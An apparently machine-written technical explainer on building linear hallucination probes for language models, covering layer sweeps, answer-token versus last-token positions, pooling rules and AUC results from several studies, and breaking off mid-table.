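# Which layer, which token and which pooling rule to use in hallucination probes

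## What a hallucination probe reads

A hallucination probe is a small classifier that takes a large language model's internal activations as input and estimates whether the model is hallucinating, meaning that it is stating something false or unsupported as fact. Typical examples are fabricated names, dates and citations. These are hard to spot from the text alone because models write them as fluently as everything else.

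Other ways to catch hallucinations include breaking an answer into claims and checking each against a search engine, or asking the model the same question many times and seeing whether the answers agree. Both take far more work than generating the answer itself. A probe adds very little work because it uses numbers the model already computes as it writes. Once those numbers exist, the probe in *Grounding Probes* (2026) scores a response in under half a millisecond.

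The builder of a probe has to choose which layer of the model to read, which token or tokens to read, and how to combine several readings into one score. Published systems differ on all three. The best-known probe for long answers, described in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), reads a layer 95% of the way through the model. That is well past the middle layers, which are often said to be the best ones to read. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) makes that claim in its title.

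### Layers, tokens and the grid between them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. It uses the vector from the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. It then picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from the vectors of other tokens, while the feed-forward network works on one token's vector at a time. Neither part replaces the vector. As Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) set out in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a survey of methods for measuring a model's uncertainty, each part computes an update and adds it to what is already there:

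state after layer ℓ = state after layer ℓ−1 + attention update + feed-forward update

This running total is called the residual stream. Its value for one token after one layer is a hidden state, or activation. Because the hidden state is a sum, at a deep layer it includes the contributions of all the layers below, but a later update can cancel an earlier one. The arithmetic doesn't determine which layer makes a given signal easiest to read, so builders have to find out by experiment.

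The hidden states for one answer form a grid, with tokens along the horizontal axis and layers up the vertical one. Each column holds one token's hidden states at every layer, and each row holds the hidden states of all the tokens at one layer. The model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, which are common sizes for a small open model. A 200-token answer from such a model fills 6,400 cells with about 26 million numbers, and the simplest probe reads only the 4,096 numbers in one cell.

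Layers are easier to compare between models as a share of the total, so layer 16 of 32 is at 50% depth. The usual way to choose among them is a layer sweep, in which the builder trains one probe per layer and compares their accuracy. For the mid-layer paper, this meant keeping a single column of the grid for each of 400 examples, the one above the last token of the answer, and training separate probes on every row of it. (The column has one row more than the model has layers, because the vector that enters the first layer counts too.)

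### Why the position of a token matters

Attention runs only from later tokens back to earlier ones, so a token's hidden state at any layer can depend on the tokens before it but not on those after it.

In the sentence "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford," the state at "Connecticut" depends only on that word and the words before it. At "is", the model has not yet written the answer, but the state there determines the probabilities from which the model will pick "Hartford", so it may already contain some information about how well the model has learned the fact. The state at "Hartford" is the first to have the answer as input. If the tokenizer splits the word into "Hart" and "ford", only the state at "ford" covers the complete name.

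The last token of a text is therefore the only one whose state can draw on the whole text. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives this as the reason so many probes read the last generated token, but adds that doing so often works badly because models tend to drift or repeat themselves towards the end of an answer. Although the last state can draw on every earlier token, it holds only the information that attention actually brought over, and the model also has to use the same vector to predict the next token.

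Later tokens cannot change the hidden states of earlier ones, so a probe can score each token as soon as the model has processed it, and the score won't need revising.

### The linear probe

Most hallucination probes are linear. For a hidden state h, the probe computes

p = sigmoid(w · h + b)

where w is a list of weights as long as h, and b is a single number. The product w · h multiplies each entry of the state by its weight and adds up the results. Adding b gives the raw score, which can be any number, and the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), maps a raw score z to a value between 0 and 1. A raw score of 0 becomes 0.5, and a raw score of 2 becomes 0.88. For states of 4,096 numbers the whole probe consists of 4,097 numbers.

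Training means finding w and b from labelled examples while the language model stays unchanged. The linear baseline of Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, is a typical case. They had a model answer 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and marked each answer as right or wrong by matching it against the reference answer. They then took the hidden state at one layer and one position for each example and fitted w and b by logistic regression. This method minimises the binary cross-entropy

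loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

averaged over the examples, where y is 1 for a hallucination and 0 for a correct answer. A probe that gives 0.9 to a hallucination incurs a loss of 0.11. If it gives 0.9 to a correct answer, the loss is 2.30, so confident mistakes dominate the fit. Long answers that mix true and false details need labels for individual tokens, and a loss adapted to spans of several tokens.

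Mrykhin and Malykh chose the layer on 1,000 further questions and measured the result on another 17,944. The separation matters because, with 32 layers to try, one will look good partly by luck, and choosing the best layer on the test questions will overstate how good it is.

*Grounding Probes* argues for using a linear probe because it can recover only what the hidden states already encode linearly, whereas a deeper network may compute the answer itself and so obscure what the states contained. A linear probe can still fail at a layer where the information is present in a nonlinear form. A sweep with linear probes therefore measures how easy the signal is to read at each depth, which is what a builder needs to know, but it does not show where the model stores the information.

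### AUC and recall at 10% false positives

One common measure of a probe's performance is the AUC (AUROC in some papers), the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated item scores above a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Only the order of the scores counts, so a probe whose scores all lie between 0.01 and 0.02 can still have an AUC of 1. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, prefer AUC to plain accuracy because accuracy depends on a threshold, and no single threshold is comparable across different kinds of probe.

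On short questions, hidden states can add a good deal or almost nothing to what a classifier learns from the model's outputs. Liang and colleagues tested this by adding hidden states to a classifier that already had the model's output probabilities and 20 sampled answers. The AUC rose from 0.929 to 0.965 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on PopQA, a set of factual questions, but only from 0.894 to 0.899 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA.

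A deployed probe needs a threshold, and recall at 10% false positives is closer than AUC to what a user would experience. To measure it, one sets the threshold so that the probe wrongly flags one correct item in ten, then counts the share of hallucinations it catches. Obeso and colleagues report that on long factual answers from Llama-3.3-70B, a larger open model, their linear probe has an AUC of 0.867 and a recall of 65%. Suppose such an answer names 100 people, places and dates, 20 of which are fabricated. The probe would catch about 13 of the 20 and also flag 8 of the 80 real ones.

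The two measures can also rank probes differently. In Obeso and colleagues' tests on mathematics problems, the linear probe on the same model had an AUC of 0.864 and caught 69% of the wrong solutions at this threshold. A variant that also trains small add-on weights inside the language model had a higher AUC, 0.875, but caught only 65%. When a paper reports only the AUC, it is hard to tell how well the probe would do with few false alarms.

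### Pooling several tokens into one score

A name or an answer usually covers several tokens, so a row of the grid offers several hidden states where the user wants one verdict. Pooling is the rule that combines them. Write p₁ to pₙ for the probe's scores on the n tokens in question. The four common rules are these:

| Rule | Pooled score |
|---|---|
| Last-token | pₙ |
| Mean | (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n |
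| Max | the largest of p₁, …, pₙ |
| Attention | a₁p₁ + … + aₙpₙ, with weights aₜ = exp(q · hₜ) / Σⱼ exp(q · hⱼ) |

In attention pooling, q is a second list of weights, trained jointly with w and b. The exponentials make all the aₜ positive, and the division makes them add up to 1, so the result is a weighted average in which training determines how much each token counts.

Suppose a model invents a person called Margit Holberg, and its vocabulary splits the name into "Mar", "git", "Hol" and "berg". The probe gives these tokens scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4. The name's score is 0.4 if we use the last token, 0.375 if we use the mean and 0.8 if we use the maximum. With a threshold of 0.5, only the maximum flags the name, although the hidden states and the probe are the same in each case. With attention pooling, the result depends on the learned weights. Equal weights would give the mean and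 miss the name, but weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1 would give a score of 0.63 and flag it.

Taking the maximum score keeps a strong signal on one token from being diluted by its neighbours. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) uses it for this purpose in probes that detect misuse of Google's models, where the harmful part may be a small piece of a very long prompt. But every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. If each token of a correct text had an independent 1% chance of crossing the threshold, the maximum would wrongly flag about 4% of four-token names and 95% of 300-token answers. Real scores are not independent, since neighbouring states share most of their context, so the true figures would be less extreme, but false alarms would still be much less likely over a name than over a page.

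So far, the probe has scored each token and the pooling rule has combined the scores. One can also pool the hidden states into a single vector and run the probe once on that vector. Harvey, Loevlie and Hughes (2025), in *Synthetic Data Reveals Generalization Gaps in Correlated Multiple Instance Learning*, draw the same distinction for medical scans, where a classifier must make one diagnosis from many image slices. How much it matters whether scoring or pooling comes first depends on the pooling rule.

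With mean pooling and a linear probe, it matters little whether the states or the scores are averaged. The raw score of an average state equals the average of the raw scores, and the formula for the mean probe in McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, can be read either way. The same equality holds for attention pooling, because its weights add up to 1. The results differ only when the sigmoid is applied before averaging. For example, sigmoid scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4 average 0.375. Their raw scores are about −2.20, −1.39, 1.39 and −0.41, which average −0.65, and the sigmoid turns that into 0.34.

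With maximum pooling, it matters a great deal whether the probe scores the tokens before pooling or pools their hidden states first. Pooling hidden states by maximum means taking the largest value separately in each entry of the vector. Suppose two tokens have the two-entry states (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the probe has w = (1, −1) and b = 0. The raw scores are 2 and −2, so the maximum score is 2, or 0.88 after the sigmoid. The entry-by-entry maximum of the states is (2, 2), a vector the model never computed for any token, and its raw score is 0, or 0.5 after the sigmoid. *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2018), the source of attention pooling, warned that the maximum may suit scores but not vectors. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) nevertheless includes the entry-by-entry version, on the assumption that one strongly active feature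 can reveal more than the average context does.

Pooling the states first also yields only one score for the whole stretch of text, so a user learns that something in the answer is probably wrong but not which word.

No single pooling rule works best in every study. In *H-Node Attack and Defense in Large Language Models* (2026), using the last token beat taking the mean on all four models, but McKenzie and colleagues found that last-token probes were consistently poor at detecting high-stakes conversations. The difference may partly be due to which tokens are pooled. Bajwa and Poesio found that 53% of the tokens in their high-stakes training examples were formatting markers, identical in every example, which diluted the pooled signal, so they removed the markers before pooling.

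## The signal peaks at the words that state the answer

In the sentence "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the last token belongs to a remark about the city, and the answer comes several tokens earlier. A probe at the last token therefore depends on how much information attention has carried forward from "Hartford". In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found that a probe usually does better if it reads the answer directly. Several later studies of token choice start from that result.

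The exact answer tokens are those that, if changed, would alter whether the answer is correct, whatever the model writes afterwards. Replacing "Hartford" with "Boston" makes the sentence false, but replacing "iconic" with "old" does not, so "iconic" is not part of the exact answer.

### One probe for every layer and token

Orgad and colleagues tested two small open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, each in a base version, trained only to continue text, and an Instruct version, trained further to follow instructions. The models answered questions from ten datasets. Three require recalling facts from memory: TriviaQA, HotpotQA (where the model has to combine several facts) and Movies (where it has to say who played a given character). Two more supply Wikipedia text with the question. The other five cover arithmetic word problems (Math), the sentiment of film reviews (IMDB), what a pronoun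 refers to (Winogrande and Winobias) and whether one sentence follows from another (natural language inference, or NLI). Orgad and colleagues count every error as a hallucination, so only some of their results concern invented facts.

Many earlier studies made the model give a short answer immediately. Here the models could answer in any form and at any length, which is closer to ordinary use and makes the choice of token matter more. An answer counted as correct if the reference answer appeared in it before any wrong alternative, and refusals were excluded.

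They then trained a logistic regression probe at each layer and each token position. Most datasets provided 10,000 answers for training and another 10,000 for testing, though Math had only about 2,000 and 650. To compare positions, they used validation data to choose the best layer for each one, so that no position scored lower merely because its best layer differed from the others'. The probes read the output of each layer's feed-forward network instead of the full residual stream, but preliminary tests showed no significant difference between the two.

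The result is an AUC for each combination of layer and token. Middle to later layers usually have the highest AUCs. The AUC is high right after the prompt, and Orgad and colleagues suggest that the state there reflects the model's general ability to answer the question. The AUC falls as the answer begins, peaks at the exact answer tokens, then drops and partly recovers towards the end of the text. This pattern was similar for nearly all the datasets and models.

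These are the AUCs for Mistral-7B at four positions, on two datasets for the Instruct version and two for the base version:

| Token read | TriviaQA (Instruct) | Math (Instruct) | TriviaQA (base) | NLI (base) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Last answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Token after the answer | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Last generated token | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.77 |

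For the Instruct version, moving the probe from the last generated token to the last token of the stated answer raises the AUC by 0.14 on TriviaQA and 0.18 on Math. On TriviaQA, even a probe at the end of the question performs better than one at the last generated token.

### How large the gain is

Across all 40 combinations of model and dataset, the last answer token beat the last generated token in 38, by 0.09 on average. The direction of the effect is therefore well supported, at least for models of this size, but the gain varies a lot. On Math it was between 0.13 and 0.18 for all four models. On the three datasets that ask for facts from memory, which are closest to the problem of fabricated names and dates, it averaged 0.12 for Mistral-7B-Instruct but only about 0.03 for the other three models. Both losses came from base models on Movies. The most quoted example, Mistral-7B-Instruct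 on TriviaQA, is therefore a poor guide to the gain a builder should expect on factual questions.

For base Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, the gain is only 0.01 (0.84 against 0.83), possibly because the model wrote little after the answer, which would leave the two positions close together. Something similar seems to have happened on IMDB, where the results fit the answer usually being the second-to-last token of the text. The AUC is 0.95 at both the second-to-last token and the last answer token, and 0.85 at both the last token of the text and the token after the answer.

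A builder who has located the answer may not even need a probe. For base Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, the lowest probability that the model gave to any of its answer tokens had an AUC of 0.85, slightly above the best probe. (For the Instruct version the same measure reached only 0.74, so there the probe added a good deal.)

The NLI result in the table is a larger exception, with the end of the question beating the answer by 0.04, but I would not put much weight on it when choosing a token for detecting made-up facts. NLI is an odd case for this model because the average probability of its answer tokens has an AUC of 0.02. Reversing that ranking would give 0.98, far better than either probe. Perhaps the model was right almost only when it chose one particular label out of the three, and chose that label with unusually low probability.

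The best token position carries over between tasks better than a trained probe does. When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another, most AUCs stayed above 0.5, although their measure also counted a consistently reversed ranking as a success. The transferred probes rarely beat an untrained baseline, the lowest raw output score among the answer tokens. Transfer worked better between tasks that need similar skills, such as TriviaQA and Movies. Someone building a probe for a new task can reasonably start with the answer tokens but will probably need new training data.

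### The last answer token and the first

When an answer covered several tokens, Orgad and colleagues found that probes worked better on its last token than on its first or on the token just before the answer, presumably because the last token is the only one of the three whose state covers the whole answer. The token after the answer did about as well on most datasets, so a probe that reads one token too late usually performs only slightly worse.

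Niu, Haddadi and Pang (2025), in *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection*, made a similar comparison on short answers, which averaged between 10 and 17.5 tokens. They compared the first and last tokens of the whole reply, without locating the answer inside it. On TriviaQA, the AUC for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.849 at the first token, 0.878 at the second-to-last and 0.890 at the last. The last token also scored higher than the first on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and in both tests of the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo. Its lead ranged from 0.026 to 0.041. They scaled each hidden state by a measure of agreement among several sampled answers, which helped the probes, so the gaps might be different for unmodified states.

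With output probabilities, the first answer token is much more useful. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, took the model's 100 most probable candidates for the first meaningful token of the answer, rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1, and computed

confidence = 1 − H / log 100, where H = −Σ p log p

H is the entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread. The confidence is 1 if one of the 100 candidates has all the probability and 0 if all are equally likely. Across two datasets and three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, this confidence had a mean AUC of 0.820, compared with 0.793 for a method that sampled ten further answers and checked whether they agreed in meaning. Gabriel and Wang warn that their measure will miss errors that the model makes with high confidence.

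Later tokens are less informative here because the model conditions their probabilities on the earlier ones. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) gives the example of a request to explain Obama, paired with the answer "Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone".

That paper reports that Llama-3-8B gave "Harry Potter" a probability near zero, since it conflicts with the question, but gave the rest of the title probabilities close to the maximum. Averaging over the whole title would hide the error, more so for longer titles. Snel and Oh (2025) report a similar advantage for the first token of hallucinated passages in source-based answers, in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*.

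The two findings are compatible. The probability of the first answer token is computed from the hidden state at the token before it, and measures how open the choice of answer still was. The hidden state at the last answer token reflects the answer the model chose. Anyone using both signals should therefore read them at different tokens.

### Finding the answer tokens

Probing the exact answer requires first locating it in the reply. For tasks with only a few possible answers, Orgad and colleagues used simple rules. For open questions, they searched the reply for the reference answer. If it wasn't there, they gave the question and the reply to Mistral-7B-Instruct and asked it to copy out the short answer, allowing up to five attempts to produce text that matched a passage in the reply. They dropped every question for which this failed, so that a failed extraction could not signal a wrong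 answer.

This procedure still finds most correct answers with a string search and most wrong ones with a language model. If the language model tends to include an extra word in the answers it extracts, a probe could learn to recognise that word's position instead of the error. Orgad and colleagues note that a model could extract every answer, correct or not, and say they chose the mixed method for efficiency.

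A live system has no reference answer to search for, so it would have to run an extraction model on each reply. This adds delay and normally means waiting until the reply is complete. Extraction seems feasible, since in a trial on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, the four models successfully extracted answers from 95% to 99% of their own replies. But the published AUCs cover only replies with an answer to extract, and a live system also has to handle replies without one. A long biography poses a further problem because it contains dozens of factual claims, and no question singles one out.

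Scoring every token and trusting the high scores is risky. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) found that probes trained on the last token of a statement also give confident scores to earlier words, before the statement contains anything that could be true or false. For short replies, an easy alternative is to read the last token of the first sentence, as *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* does.

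Niu and colleagues let training find the useful tokens. Their detector, HaMI, needs only one label per reply. It scores every token and averages the highest scores, using the top two for a reply of 10 to 19 tokens. Training pushes this average up for hallucinated replies and down for correct ones:

loss = 1 − (top average in a hallucinated reply) + (top average in a correct reply)

A further term keeps the scores of neighbouring tokens similar. In the paper's examples, the highest-scoring tokens lie in or near the exact answer, although the detector never received the answer's position. HaMI beat a probe on the last token by 0.007 to 0.030 in the four comparisons described above. The gain is modest, but HaMI doesn't need an extraction model. On Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, it worked best at layers 12 to 16, or 38% to 50% depth.

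### Evidence from the question and from the answer

The state at "Hartford" can draw on the question through attention, so it may reflect how well the name fits "capital of Connecticut". It may also reflect something about the answer on its own. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using four sets of factual questions.

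One study trained ordinary linear probes and recorded the verdict on each answer. It then blocked attention from all later tokens to the key words of the question, such as "South Carolina" and "capital", in every layer up to the one the probe reads. Answers were labelled question-anchored if the verdict flipped and answer-anchored if it stayed the same. The probe's scores changed a lot for question-anchored answers and hardly at all for answer-anchored ones. Some of that contrast follows from how the groups were defined, but blocking randomly chosen question words had little effect on either group, so the key words seem to matter.

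Two other tests showed the same division between question-anchored and answer-anchored answers. The first, token patching, started with correct answers and replaced the key words of each question with those of another question, which made the answers wrong. The probe's prediction flipped much more often for question-anchored answers than for answer-anchored ones. The second test removed the question and ran only the answer through the model. Scores changed substantially for question-anchored answers but stayed nearly constant for answer-anchored ones.

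Question-anchored answers were more often correct and tended to concern better-known people and things. Luo and colleagues conclude that the question route dominates when the model has learned the fact, and the answer route when it hasn't. Part of this link could be a by-product of the method. If the probe tends to predict "hallucination" when information from the question is blocked, the predictions that flip would mostly be those that were originally "correct". The question-anchored group would then consist mostly of answers the probe had judged correct, usually rightly. Counting the flips in each direction separately would show how large this effect is.

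The name "answer route" has a similar problem. The same division appeared when the probe read the token just before the answer, where the state cannot contain anything about the answer's words. An unchanged verdict therefore doesn't prove that the evidence came from the answer. The test without the question supports that claim better.

With these reservations, the two routes could plausibly explain the two peaks in Orgad and colleagues' map. A probe right after the prompt can use only evidence from the question, while one at the answer tokens can also use evidence from the answer. The support for this explanation is indirect, because Luo and colleagues probed positions in the reply, not the end of the prompt.

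The distinction also helped detection. A probe could predict from the hidden state which group an answer belonged to, with AUCs between 0.75 and 0.93 on three of the models. Using its output to weight two specialised probes, one for each group, raised the AUC on TriviaQA with Llama-3-8B from 0.776 to 0.812, whereas a combination of two ordinary probes reached 0.787. Adjusting how strongly the answer tokens attend to the question raised it further, to 0.831, but that method requires the key words of both question and answer and a second run of the text through the model with the altered attention.

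Builders can also misjudge what a probe has learned when it can score well from the answer text alone. *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?* examined probes for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from documents that a search system supplies. On a set of financial questions about long documents, the answer text alone accounted for 80.6% of a probe's performance above the baseline. On another set, where Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the wrong answers, probes did almost as well without the question and document as with them. Such a probe may have learned how wrong answers in the dataset tend to sound, which is of little use if a real model's errors sound different. On TruthfulQA, where people wrote the answers, the answer text alone was much less informative. Builders can check their own data by removing the question and any source text and measuring how much of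 the AUC remains.

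## Reading before the answer is written, and how the best layer moves

A probe that reads only the prompt takes the hidden state at the last prompt token and predicts whether the model's answer will be correct. It cannot learn how wrong answers tend to be worded, because the model has not written its answer yet. If the probe predicts a wrong answer, the system can pass the question to a stronger model, look up information or decline to answer before the user sees any text.

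Many published layer sweeps use this position, which needs only one column of the grid and no decision about where the answer ends. The best layer in these sweeps ranges from the very bottom of the network to 95% depth. Some of that spread is noise, and some seems to depend on the model.

### What the last prompt token can reveal

Models usually draw each token at random from the probabilities they compute, so the same question can get different answers. Suppose a user asks a model ten times for the capital of Connecticut and gets "Hartford" seven times and "New Haven" three times. The state at the last prompt token is identical in all ten runs, so a probe that reads it gives all ten answers the same score. The best score it could give is 0.3, the model's chance of getting this question wrong. That score can't distinguish the three wrong answers from the seven right ones.

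A high AUC can hide this limit. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) gives an example with two questions and ten answers to each. The model gets nine answers right on the first question and one right on the second, and a detector assigns a confidence of 1 to all answers to the first question and 0 to all answers to the second. Its AUC is 0.9 over all twenty answers but 0.5 within each question. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) points out that any detector that gives all answers to a question the same score gets exactly 0.5 on the within-question measure. Much of the AUC of detectors that read the answer can also come from differences between questions. In that paper's tests on TruthfulQA, the performance of one such detector, HARP, fell noticeably more than that of two others when only answers to the same question were compared.

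If the model always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding), the prompt fixes the answer, so a probe that reads only the prompt could in principle predict every mistake. In practice, such probes seem to measure something closer to how familiar the subject is. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters under greedy decoding. One of the wrong answers that the probe scored highest was Mistral-7B-Instruct giving A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882. Among the right answers, those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest. Questions to which a model replied "I don't know" scored lowest. A probe like this can flag facts the model has probably never learned, but it will tend to miss mistakes about well-known people.

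Part of the signal may also come from the wording of the question. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether each tested model would answer a question correctly, using only a text embedding of the question from a separate OpenAI model. On TriviaQA, the better of their two classifiers had AUCs between 0.83 and 0.90 and beat the probe on all six models. The comparison slightly favors that classifier, a set of decision trees, because the probe used only the difference between the model's average states for correct and wrong answers. Still, an AUC of 0.8 on trivia questions doesn't by itself show that a probe has found anything about the model's own knowledge.

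Transfer to new questions is better evidence. When both detectors were trained on TriviaQA and tested on questions about birth years and about which country a city is in, the probe beat the text classifiers on all six models, by 0.06 to 0.22 AUC. Presumably the text classifiers had learned which trivia topics were hard, while the probe had found something that also applied to other facts. The probe did not transfer to GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, where its AUCs were between 0.50 and 0.60.

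Prompt length can be a shortcut too. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), prompt length alone predicted better than chance whether a model would solve each of 444 programming tasks. To correct for this, the paper regressed each of the 2,560 entries of the hidden state on prompt length and trained the probe only on the residuals. Builders of prompt-only probes can apply the same correction to any countable surface feature.

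Reading only the prompt can be most useful when a model is consistently wrong, because sampling more answers then reveals no disagreement. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) examined questions about financial documents that a model answered the same way in all eight samples. Signals from the output fell towards chance on these answers, but a probe that read the model's state before generation had AUCs of 0.70 to 0.73 on the FinQA dataset. Reading the answer as well added a smaller gain for two of the models. The paper did not establish the probe's advantage on a second dataset, TAT-QA, where the consistently answered questions included only 44 to 74 wrong answers.

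### Before the answer or at its end

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduced the two positions that later studies compare. The token before generation is the last token of the prompt. The second-last token is the last token of the answer, and is called second-last because a special marker that closes the reply follows it.

Kossen and colleagues' probes predict semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers to one question differ in meaning. To compute it, they sampled ten answers, grouped those that implied each other, and took the entropy of the groups' shares, just as Gabriel and Wang took the entropy of token probabilities. The entropy is 0 if all ten answers mean "Hartford", and 1.03 if five mean Hartford, three New Haven and two Boston. Kossen and colleagues then divided the questions into high and low entropy and trained a linear probe to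 predict the class from a single hidden state. The training doesn't require labeling answers as right or wrong.

Semantic entropy is a property of the question rather than of any one answer, so the last prompt token should be a good place to read it. On short answers, the AUC for predicting high entropy was between 0.7 and 0.95 at the second-last token and slightly lower before generation. Probes trained on correctness also did about equally well at the two positions. One of the highest results, from probes on Llama-2-7B with the biomedical dataset BioASQ, probably came from a shortcut. These probes did very well even in early layers, and Kossen and colleagues suspect that they had merely learned to recognise yes-no questions, which allow few different answers.

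Kossen and colleagues found that entropy probes outperformed probes trained on correctness on datasets that neither had seen in training, by an average of 0.02 to 0.11 depending on the model. Low entropy does not guarantee a correct answer, though, because a model can repeat the same false one. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) found that an adapted entropy probe performed near chance on two datasets of freely generated answers, RAGTruth and HaluBench. On RAGTruth, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57, so that result is weak evidence against entropy probes in particular. On HaluBench, probes trained on correctness labels reached 0.91, so the entropy target probably was the problem there. The adapted probe used a small neural network and averaged states from the answer, so neither result tests the original linear probe.

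Mrykhin and Malykh compared the two positions with a stronger probe. Their method, Prompt Embedding Probes, inserts a few extra vectors into the model's input and trains them together with the probe, leaving the model unchanged. With M extra vectors and hidden states of d numbers, it trains M × d + d + 1 parameters, or about 25,000 when M is 5 and d is 4,096. Like a learned instruction, the extra vectors change the later hidden states so that the linear probe can separate right answers from wrong ones more easily. At the second-last token of Qwen3-8B's answers to TriviaQA, adding these vectors raised the AUC from 0.762 to 0.856.

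The same method also worked before generation. Across three sizes of Qwen3 and three datasets, it beat an ordinary linear probe in eight of nine cases, even though the linear probe read the second-last token and could draw on the finished answer. A better probe can therefore make up for reading earlier, though the answer may still add information, since the two probes differ in both method and position.

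Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, measured more directly how much a detector gains from reading the answer. The first version of their method was called HALT, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu use the name DRIFT for an unrelated detector. DRIFT reads all the question's tokens at one layer and estimates the probability that the model can answer correctly. Its detector is a small nonlinear network with 3 to 37 million parameters, and it adds less than 0.1% to the computation needed to generate one token.

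They tested three models on TriviaQA and three other question sets. NQ-Open and WebQuestions also ask for short factual answers, while MMLU-Pro contains multiple-choice questions from professional and academic subjects. Each model gave one answer per question, and GPT-4o judged it against the reference answer. These are the AUCs for the question alone and for the question with the answer added:

| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | MMLU-Pro | WebQuestions |
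|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.821 → 0.890 | 0.799 → 0.838 | 0.712 → 0.779 | 0.808 → 0.828 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.873 → 0.940 | 0.833 → 0.884 | 0.822 → 0.871 | 0.840 → 0.877 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.839 → 0.888 | 0.830 → 0.860 | 0.747 → 0.759 | 0.796 → 0.831 |

Adding the answer helped in all 12 cases, but only by 0.044 on average, so the question alone provides most of the signal on these datasets. This fits the high AUC that Orgad and colleagues found right after the prompt. But each model wrote only one answer per question, so the table measures how well DRIFT ranks questions. The answer tokens would matter more with several sampled answers to the same question.

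The gain seems to grow gradually as the detector uses more of the answer. In a separate test on TriviaQA with Qwen2.5-7B, the AUC rose from 0.822 with the first 5% of the answer's tokens to 0.871 with all of them. These figures must come from a weaker setup than the main results, where the question alone gave 0.873, so only the upward trend is informative.

Bhatnagar and colleagues also compared pooling rules at layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B. A simple network had an AUC of 0.932 with the last token's state, 0.921 with the mean of all states and 0.909 with their entry-by-entry maximum. A small transformer with attention pooling reached 0.940. This equals the best score with the answer included, so these tests probably included the answer too. The transformer also lets the token states exchange information before pooling, so we can't attribute its lead of less than 0.01 to attention pooling alone.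 For a probe that reads short questions and answers, using only the last token's state seems to lower the AUC very little.

### Do the last layers discard the signal?

In DRIFT, Bhatnagar and colleagues trained a separate detector on each of the 29 rows of Qwen2.5-7B's grid, using about 5,800 questions from WebQuestions. The AUC rises from the early layers to 0.877 near layer 20 of 28, or 71% depth, and then declines. They plot the decline and describe it as gradual but don't state the AUC at the final layer, so the sweep favours layer 20 without giving the exact loss in AUC from reading layer 28 instead.

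The sweep's peak of 0.877 equals DRIFT's score on WebQuestions with the answer included, whereas the question alone gave 0.840. The sweep therefore probably used questions and answers together, and the best layer for the question alone could be different.

The paper's explanation is that the model forms some internal sense of confidence but doesn't need it to choose the next word, so the last few layers discard it. This is possible, since later updates can cancel earlier ones in the residual stream. The sweep is consistent with this explanation but doesn't test it. The signal may still be present at the last layer but harder for a detector to pick out from limited training data, because the vector there also carries a lot of information about vocabulary.

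The explanation is also less convincing right after a prompt than in the middle of a sentence. If the model answers "Hartford" straight away, the next token is the answer, and its probability depends on the model's uncertainty about the city, so the last layers should retain that uncertainty. But if the model begins with "The capital of Connecticut is", the next token is "The", and uncertainty about the city hardly affects its probability.

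Kossen and colleagues' results partly support this. For short answers, the AUC generally rose towards the later layers. For full-sentence answers, it peaked at intermediate layers more often, and Kossen and colleagues likewise suggest that the last layers are occupied with predicting the next token. But the AUC also rose towards the later layers at the second-last token of short answers, where the model has little left to predict except the end of the answer and the entropy signal was still easy to read.

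The layers they chose for their summary results complicate the picture further. For each model, they took the five neighbouring layers with the highest average AUC, separately for entropy probes and correctness probes:

| Model | Answer | Layers in model | Best for entropy | Best for correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
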